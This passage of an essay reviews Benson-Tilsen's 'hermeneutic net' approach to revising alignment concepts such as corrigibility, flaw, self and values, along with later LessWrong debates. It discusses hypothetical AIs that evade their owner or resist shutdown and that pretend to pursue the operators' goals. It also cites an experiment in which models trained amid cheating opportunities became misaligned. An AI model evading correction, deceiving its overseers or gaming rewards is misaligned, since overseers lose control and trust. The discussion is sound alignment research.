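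The robot would rather be switched off than compromise, but it prefers evading its owner to either. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. As with the agent that takes its programmers apart for information, the robot has no reason to defer once it has learned the standard, and an AI that foresees this may resist from the start. With the numbers above, the robot lets itself be switched off only if it loses more than 2 points by evading its owner. *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach* disputes how strong an objection this is, and notes that Arbital offers many heuristic arguments but only one worked example. It allows that making an AI uncertain about its utility function may have other difficulties that nobody can resolve.

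With "departure", the robot can score perfectly by its own standard and still believe that it is flawed. But this belief may not affect what the robot does, just as an embezzler can know what his employer wants and still steal. Arbital points out that when U and V differ, the AI has a reason to make people think it is pursuing V. The proposition about not deceiving operators would then be false of an agent that is corrigible according to Benson-Tilsen's other sentence. So the researcher has to revise either "belief", so that believing in a departure involves caring about it, or "value", so that an agent can hold a value and treat it as provisional.

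They might also revise "self". Benson-Tilsen also describes corrigibility as the agent treating the human as though the human were inside the boundary of its own agency. If the robot departed from the owner's wishes, it would then be failing by the standard of the robot and owner together, so it would have a reason to mind. But it might also decide that the owner is the faulty part and start correcting her, so the new "self" must allow only the owner to make corrections. "Intention" needs work too, because the owner never thought about the cat when she chose the scores. What she meant has to include what she would have said if asked, which brings in "counterfactual", also on the list.

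Arbital suggests a third variant of "flaw", in which the agent would need to believe that whatever it concludes about its own values will be wrong, even after it has allowed for this. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever he chooses, he then has a reason to have chosen the other. For the AI, shutting down would be the only conclusion that avoids this problem. Arbital leaves open whether any decision theory supports a form of this reasoning that would help with corrigibility.

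Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to alternate between such details and an overview of the main confusions and what would now help most. The overview also brings in corrections from outside the method. Here it would return to whether the owner can still stop the robot. Under "lapse", the answer depends on how hard it is to evade her, and under "departure", on whether the robot minds being stopped. Work on "self" or "value" would probably help more than a fourth variant of "flaw".

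In this illustration, switching to "departure" gains little until "self" or "value" changes too, a small case of the interdependence Benson-Tilsen describes. But the failure of the first change showed the researcher what to change next, so the researcher reached the second change by ordinary steps. The example supports preparing neighbouring concepts more than the need for leaps.

### How the combinations multiply

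If ten concepts have three variants each, there are

3¹⁰ = 59,049

ways to choose one variant of each. A researcher who spent ten minutes on every combination, eight hours a day, would need about 1,230 working days, or nearly five years. For all 104 words the number is 3¹⁰⁴, about 4 × 10⁴⁹. So the method depends on good pruning, which means rejecting bad options early.

Pruning can be very effective when two variants clash. Ten concepts with three variants each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 9 combinations of variants, so there are only 405 to check. Rejecting one of them, such as "departure" together with the old idea of "self", removes 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of all ten concepts. Benson-Tilsen recommends this kind of comparison, asking which variants of two related concepts would together make the most sense of a proposition that contains both. It works only if people can recognise a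 bad pair before they have settled the other eight concepts, and it can't find the right variant of a concept if that variant wasn't among the original three.

### Difficulties that the essay admits

Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest part is coming up with possibilities that are both new and potentially useful. People who guess freely without good pruning tend to make the same mistakes in every guess, and may all overlook the same impossibility proof. "Lapse" and "departure", for example, both assume a definite standard to fall short of. If no such standard exists, thousands of combinations fail together, and testing them all reveals little more than testing one.

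Doubt can also go too far. In what Benson-Tilsen calls "Wittgenstein's tarpit", people stop asking what a word means and start asking whether it means anything. Benson-Tilsen considers this a healthy question, but it can become a habit of rejecting every idea used to explain another. A researcher who defines "flaw" by "standard" then has to defend "standard", and whatever word they use to defend it, without end.

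Benson-Tilsen denies that there is a single direction in which concepts become more basic. "Optimisation" may depend on "world" in one inquiry, while in another people need an account of agents to say what counts as a state of the world. On this view, an analysis can't build everything on a few secure concepts, whereas Lewis's joint definitions rely on vocabulary that is already clear. Without a single direction, it is harder to decide where to start, and there is one less way to tell that an analysis has made progress.

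Minds are also difficult to study because many parts of a mind make sense only inside a whole one. In *Gemini modeling* (2022), Benson-Tilsen contrasts two ways of understanding something. People predict where a tree will fall by using a mental representation of its shape and weight, which is not itself a tree. In the other example, Alice comes downstairs and ignores the cereal cupboard until she notices green bananas on the counter. An observer can infer that she thought the cereal had run out, then concluded from the bananas that somebody had been shopping. The observer does this by entertaining the same proposition as Alice, "There are Cheerios in the cupboard", and working out its consequences.

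Benson-Tilsen calls this gemini modelling, because the observer's mind contains a twin of the thing it models. The twin works only if the observer supplies the right surroundings. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a human gene, which can perform much of its function in a mouse embryo but not in a machine that copies DNA. Similarly, a belief is fully a belief only in a mind that draws conclusions from it and acts on them. Researchers would therefore have to supply a whole mind as context to understand one element of an artificial mind, and nobody understands whole minds well enough to do that. The agent may also change as it learns or modifies itself, and new elements could change the role of those that people had already understood, so any concept that describes the agent has to remain provisional.

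The human observer's own mind causes the last difficulty. Benson-Tilsen imagines being a bat by closing both eyes and picturing a ghostly cloud of points in space. The picture is probably wrong, but it assumes, probably correctly, that the bat thinks in three dimensions. Someone who didn't notice this assumption would be badly confused if they had to redesign the bat for a four-dimensional world. They would take three-dimensional space to be simply how things are, when it is also something both minds have to model.

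Benson-Tilsen calls this "silently imputing the ghost in the machine" and distinguishes it from ordinary anthropomorphism, such as assuming that an alien gets angry, because the hidden assumption may concern something much more general than anger. People ask whether an alien would prefer vanilla or chocolate ice cream, and forget to ask in what way it wants anything. This difficulty directly threatens the unpacking of "flaw". A researcher may find it easy to imagine believing "I am flawed" because a human who believes it usually also feels some pull to do better, which the robot that knew of its departure lacked.

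### Language models and feedback

Benson-Tilsen applied the same point in 2023 to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Some people expected these models to become fully general intelligences once they could try experiments and see the results. Benson-Tilsen suspected that they were imagining how much more they themselves could do with such feedback than without it, and assuming the model would gain as much. In a human, feedback activates a great deal of existing learning machinery. Benson-Tilsen held that a language model has no such machinery, and that its training is no substitute for what evolution and society provide.

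Developers have since made much more use of feedback. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes one method, in which developers give models problems whose answers can be graded precisely, then train them on the reasoning that led to good answers. Demski expected rapid progress, but reported that models asked to prove a new theorem typically produced a plausible argument with a basic logical error.

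On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. The AI evaluator METR had already found in August that mathematical discovery was speeding up (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026).

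These systems helped solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics without whatever human learning machinery they lack. This is strong evidence against reading the 2023 remark as a reason to expect little from feedback. Benson-Tilsen's objection to the inference still holds, because imagining how feedback would help a person is a poor way to find out what it does for a language model, even when the results are impressive. In a later comment, Benson-Tilsen admitted being confused about how to update on what language models are good at.

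The proof also leaves open whether such systems can supply the kind of concept the hermeneutic net is for. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may well contain new ideas, but nobody has yet extracted them in a form a mathematician could learn. A researcher with three candidate meanings for "flaw" also has no checker comparable to Lean, which can accept or reject each step of a proof.

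## 2024 to 2026: objections, restatements and later use

The lack of any such check was already a complaint in 2024, when the essay appeared on LessWrong. People tend to assume that a confident speaker understands a subject better than a hesitant one. One LessWrong reader welcomed the essay because they had wanted a way to explain why someone who admits to being confused about a concept may understand the problem better. Ḥaḥam is a fair example of the opposite case, since he stays confident about honesty after losing track of what it was for. But admitting confusion is a sign of understanding only when the person can also say what doesn't fit.

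A longer comment on Benson-Tilsen's essay objected to the list of 104 words. Many of them, such as "probability" and "cause", belong to sciences with mature theories, and the commenter saw no need for philosophers to define them again. The commenter wanted researchers to concentrate on the confusing subjects, such as agency, value and ethics, and to specify these in terms of the established sciences rather than one another. A theory of agency, for instance, would have to fit with causal inference and learning theory. The commenter then wanted researchers to test their theories by building AI agents that embody them and observing the agents in simulated worlds, like those of the games *Minecraft* and *The Sims*, and later in restricted real settings.

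Benson-Tilsen denies that concepts become more basic in any single direction, which answers part of this. In Newcomb's problem, people agree about the probabilities and the causes, but not about which should guide the player's choice. Neither probability theory nor the science of causes settles that. So people who study agency may have to ask new questions about "cause", though epidemiologists can go on using the word as before.

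The denial does not answer the demand for tests, because a test needs no foundation. Suppose researchers build a delivery robot that counts its owner as part of itself, and put it in a simulated house. If the robot starts correcting her, the new concept of "self" has failed, whether or not "self" is more basic than "value". Success would be weaker evidence, because a robot built on a language model might defer to its owner because its training text describes many deferential assistants, even if the theory is wrong. Benson-Tilsen wants corrections from outside the method, and experiments like this could supply some, but the essay doesn't propose any.

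### "Barely anything"

In May 2025, in another LessWrong thread, Benson-Tilsen described asking alignment researchers how their daily work would help to prevent AGI from killing everyone. They usually answered, in essence, that some concept, such as planning, seems relevant, and that they had formalised a small aspect of it and would work on that for a week, a month or a year before checking what it had taught them about planning. They defended this by arguing that mathematics and science have always advanced this way, and that the central problems appear everywhere, so people who follow tractable questions eventually reach them.

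Benson-Tilsen called this streetlighting, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there, but also called the defence "largely correct". Benson-Tilsen objected only that such research is probably too slow to make AI safe in time, and that working more directly on the philosophical problems might be faster. This claim is more modest than the essay's conjecture about valleys and easier to defend, since it doesn't assume that some improvements can't be reached by single steps. But the case for the net then depends on how much time it would save, and nobody has tried it on a large enough scale to find out.

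Benson-Tilsen also played down the essay's proposed solution, describing it as "barely anything", a few guesses about how to work, and considered the discussion of the problem more important. Benson-Tilsen thought the essay had underemphasised the claim that people's half-formed concepts, intuitions and propositions already contain unused guidance, and that researchers could make a lot of progress by bringing them to bear on one another.

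Another participant asked what that would look like. They set aside anything experiments can test, as too closely tied to particular models, and proofs, because they need starting assumptions that nobody has yet. They also set aside settled philosophy, reasoning that otherwise the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who tried between the world wars to put philosophy on a logical and empirical footing, would have solved alignment already. They asked what was left and what would stop it from disappearing into self-reference. The reply was "From scratch but not from scratch", with links to another comment and to the essay.

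That hardly answers the challenge, but the challenge was also a little unfair, because Benson-Tilsen had just endorsed most step-by-step research, and the method has researchers collect formal concepts and ask what each one fails to do. Researchers can also still rely on judgements about cases. Few people who have thought about the cat on the garden path will accept an account of "flaw" on which the robot has none, so such a judgement can rule out a concept. However, people learned to make these judgements with the old concepts. Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium applies again, because Benson-Tilsen gives no way to tell which judgements are credible to begin with.

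### From ancient Greece to the moon

In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen published *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, written in a day and, by its own account, without evidence or justification. It draws on about a decade of attempts at the problem. Benson-Tilsen doesn't especially recommend that anyone else try, and thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important. Making humans more intelligent also seemed to Benson-Tilsen a better investment than alignment research.

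For those who want to try anyway, one of the main recommendations is a game called Builder/Breaker. The builder proposes a design for a useful and safe AGI, and the breaker looks for the reason it can't work. One person can play both parts. Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to play five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He advises beginners to use complete designs, because somebody who works on a single component can move the difficulty into another without noticing. After a failure, the player should propose a sweeping generalisation, of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to break that too.

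The conversation between Ḥaḥam and Rasha is a game of this kind. Used with the hermeneutic net, it would provide a way to test a set of revised concepts. Researchers who had replaced "flaw" with "departure" could write out a design in the new terms and see whether the old refutation still worked. It did in the earlier illustration, because the robot could know about its departure and not mind. However, the game can't expose a mistake that builder and breaker both make, and it tests a design only against the objections that somebody thought of.

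A commenter asked what would count as proper alignment research, and gave some examples of current work. In one, training models in an environment full of opportunities to cheat made them misaligned, unless the researchers presented cheating as a good act. Benson-Tilsen thought that some of this was good research and useful for making the risks of AI clear to others, but that it barely made sense to call it alignment research. The explanation was an analogy, which Benson-Tilsen called tacky, with people in ancient Greece who want to reach the moon:

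- Most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye.
- Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, is like learning to grind stone. It might eventually lead to telescopes, and much later to useful lenses.
- Experiments that alter a network's internal activity to change its behaviour are like mixing random substances, which might lead to explosives and then to rocket fuel.
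- Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians playing around. It leads to calculus, which a moon landing needs, but takes a very long time.

Benson-Tilsen also describes "some secret thing" that would have put the Greeks on the moon within 100 years and would solve alignment within 50. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know what it is and knows of no one who does.

The analogy shows how far away Benson-Tilsen thinks a solution is, but gives little reason to agree. It also leaves the secret thing unspecified, so it can't support the hermeneutic net over any other method. Alignment researchers can study AI systems that already plan and act, whereas the Greeks had no small rockets to practise on. It is fair to ask whether lessons from those systems will carry over to an AGI. Another commenter said that researchers at Anthropic can demonstrate phenomena in today's models, but have no scientific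 theory to justify extreme confidence that a technique will work on future ones.

A reader suggested that Benson-Tilsen debate someone who thinks agent foundations is more promising. Benson-Tilsen was willing but unsure that they would disagree, since many agent foundations researchers might agree that their work could take a very long time. Benson-Tilsen's strongest claim was that some other type of work had a better chance. Benson-Tilsen thought this claim would be frustrating to debate because it was "basically just a guess about methodology about theory".

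### Confused or merely intricate

The dispute over whether new concepts are needed became explicit in February 2026, when *We are confused about agency* argued, with about 65 per cent confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word. The word implies that people lack even the concepts they need to begin, but statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful ones. Agency may be more like biological life. Living things all evolved and obey thermodynamics, but they work through a wide variety of mechanisms, many of which biologists have to learn separately. The post advises researchers to identify particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for a learning system to have knowledge that people can read, or for one system to reliably allow another to correct it.

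A commenter listed about twenty candidates for agency and asked which qualified. The post's writer counted a dog, an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and considered a thermostat a very weak agent or not one at all. On this view, agents are a cluster of things that learn and plan to steer towards narrow targets. The cluster has no sharp boundary, and AI safety doesn't need one.

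This is a good answer to the problem of circular definitions in the thermostat example, because people can study clear examples of agents without settling the doubtful ones. It helps less with corrigibility, where a doubtful case may be the system somebody wants to build. Anyone who plans to rely on Nayebi's score-maximising assistant, for instance, needs to know whether it really accepts correction.

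Benson-Tilsen replied that agency is both intricate and confusing, and that a large literature proves little, since biology had one before Darwin. After Linnaeus classified the species, a naturalist could have declared the confusion over. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, so was still missing something fundamental. The post's writer suspected that people understand agency today more formally and completely than they understood life in 1800. The writer added that biology can't have gone long without unifying principles after Lamarck, since he and Darwin were contemporaries. That is a stretch, because Lamarck published his main work on evolution in 1809, 50 years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

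The history shows that a field can lack a fundamental idea without realising it. But this could be said of any science at any time, so it can't show that the study of agency lacks one now. The history also gives some reason to doubt the hermeneutic net. Darwin drew on years of observing animals, plants and fossils, and geneticists discovered gene regulation through experiments. Neither discovery came from analysing "life" together with the concepts around it.

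Benson-Tilsen also argued that an AI that can modify itself may discard whatever part the researchers had studied, so the core theory of agency should cover the elements that determine a mind's ultimate effects and that the mind keeps when it reflects on itself and changes. As a personal example, Benson-Tilsen said that a person who wants to change radically can still decide, permanently, never to torture anyone pointlessly. Researchers who don't understand minds in general would be unable to identify such elements. The post's writer thought it a strategic mistake to aim at the centre of what a mind is when the target is narrower, such as what trust is.

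Benson-Tilsen put rough numbers on the overlap, and said they were made up. About a quarter of the core theory is alignment, and about half of alignment is core theory. If C is the size of the core theory and A the size of alignment, the shared part is

C/4 = A/2, so C = 2A

On these numbers, working out the whole core theory would take twice as much work as alignment itself and would still leave half of alignment undone. The advice to aim at particular confusions therefore looks sensible, provided that researchers can tell in advance which quarter of the theory they need. The argument about self-modification is a reason to doubt that they can.

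The two partly agreed. Benson-Tilsen accepted that a designer may not need to understand all or even most minds. The post's writer had made this point by noting that people can write computer programs they can verify, even though they can't verify arbitrary programs. The writer agreed that nobody has the concepts needed to align an AI, which is the premise of the 2023 essay. They disagreed about how far the revision of existing concepts has to extend.

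Another commenter thought that the post had misunderstood what people mean when they call themselves confused about agency. In the commenter's view, they mean that the field's paradigm, maximising expected utility, has anomalies that point to a better one, not that the field has no paradigm. The commenter argued that researchers should follow the clearest anomalies wherever they lead, including away from the immediate needs of safety. By analogy, someone before Einstein could have mistakenly argued that physicists should concentrate on specific problems because they already had many accurate equations containing space and time.

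The post's writer answered that Einstein had started from a specific problem: observers moving at different speeds all measure the same speed of light. The writer also saw no reason to expect one elegant theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and memory. According to a further comment, such a theory should become the theory of ideal agents as those limits loosen. This is a requirement for a unified theory but, as the writer pointed out, it doesn't show that one exists.

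If the commenter is right about anomalies, alignment researchers have good reason to revise their basic concepts, but not necessarily by Benson-Tilsen's method. A physicist who pursues one anomaly changes other concepts when the anomaly requires it. The net involves preparing all of these concepts beforehand, on the suspicion that people will otherwise explain the anomaly away.

### What became of the method

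In the same thread, the post's writer asked about a missing field between AI, psychology and linguistics that Benson-Tilsen had once described to Demski. Having moved out of alignment research, Benson-Tilsen had not really written about the field and didn't know what theory it would contain. Benson-Tilsen named the essay on the hermeneutic net as the closest thing to it, and said a "distant spiritual cousin" might be Condensation, by Sam Eisenstat, who is thanked in the essay for related conversations.

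Condensation is a mathematical theory of concepts. It looks for a way to divide information into parts so that each question needs only a few of them and little is stored twice. Ordinary compression stores information in as little space as possible, but a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer one question. A cook's notes, for example, might have one page on pastry that is used in the recipes for both pies and tarts. The parts that serve many questions work somewhat like concepts, and Eisenstat studies when two good divisions of the same information have to roughly match. Like the net, condensation treats concepts as a set, and it also gives a measure of how good the set is. But it takes the questions as given, whereas Benson-Tilsen expects new concepts to change the questions.

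LessWrong lists seven later pages on the site that link to the essay, dated from July 2024 to March 2026. Six are comments, including one on the announcement of a new alignment journal, and the seventh is a post about human intelligence amplification. When the post's writer asked for work in this direction, Benson-Tilsen named three essays from November 2025 as the continuation of the net, but mentioned no attempt by anyone else to carry it out. The essays belong to the series "A hermeneutic Movement of the idea of values".

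The second of them, *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), starts with the criterion that a mind's values should let people specify the direction of its ultimate effects. Benson-Tilsen treats the present idea of values as provisional, betting that people who start from it and keep revising it will arrive at concepts that meet the criterion. The essay therefore leaves "values" undefined. A precise definition would make the analysis easier, but it would fix one concept in the net while the others were still changing.

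Benson-Tilsen then asks where in a mind a value is located. A friendship consists partly of memories, habits of attention such as noticing the friend in a crowded street, and skills that work better with the friend there. If somebody lost all of these and kept only a warm feeling on seeing the friend, the feeling might soon fade. So a human value, at least at present, is made of many elements that also do other things. Unlike the robot's score of 10 for an intact parcel, it has no single location. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate.

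The essay also returns to the problem that the division of "values" had failed to handle in June 2023, when a commenter brought up democracy. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to decide, including on matters that nobody has thought of yet. That doesn't commit them to a particular budget or law. An observer could work out a ranking of outcomes afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but writing it down in advance might require simulating the debates. Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of value a process value, and argues that it lasts only if the process can absorb new ways of thinking. For example, a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology will lose control to people who understand it.

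This improves on the 2023 scheme and suggests what kind of specification to hope for. Someone who gives an AI a process value settles who decides but leaves the decisions open, which is roughly what people want from a corrigible AI.

Benson-Tilsen describes corrigibility here as a way for an agent to interpret itself. An agent with a plan it judges to be good considers that both the plan and the judgement came from a flawed human attempt to build a delegate, so the plan's existence may be a sign that the attempt went wrong. Benson-Tilsen classes this self-interpretation as a metavalue, a value that creates or changes other values. This is relevant to the problem of "departure" because the robot's belief that it is flawed can affect what it does if the belief helps shape its goals. The essay doesn't explain how to build a robot with such a metavalue, or why the robot would keep deferring to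 its owner once it had worked out what she meant.
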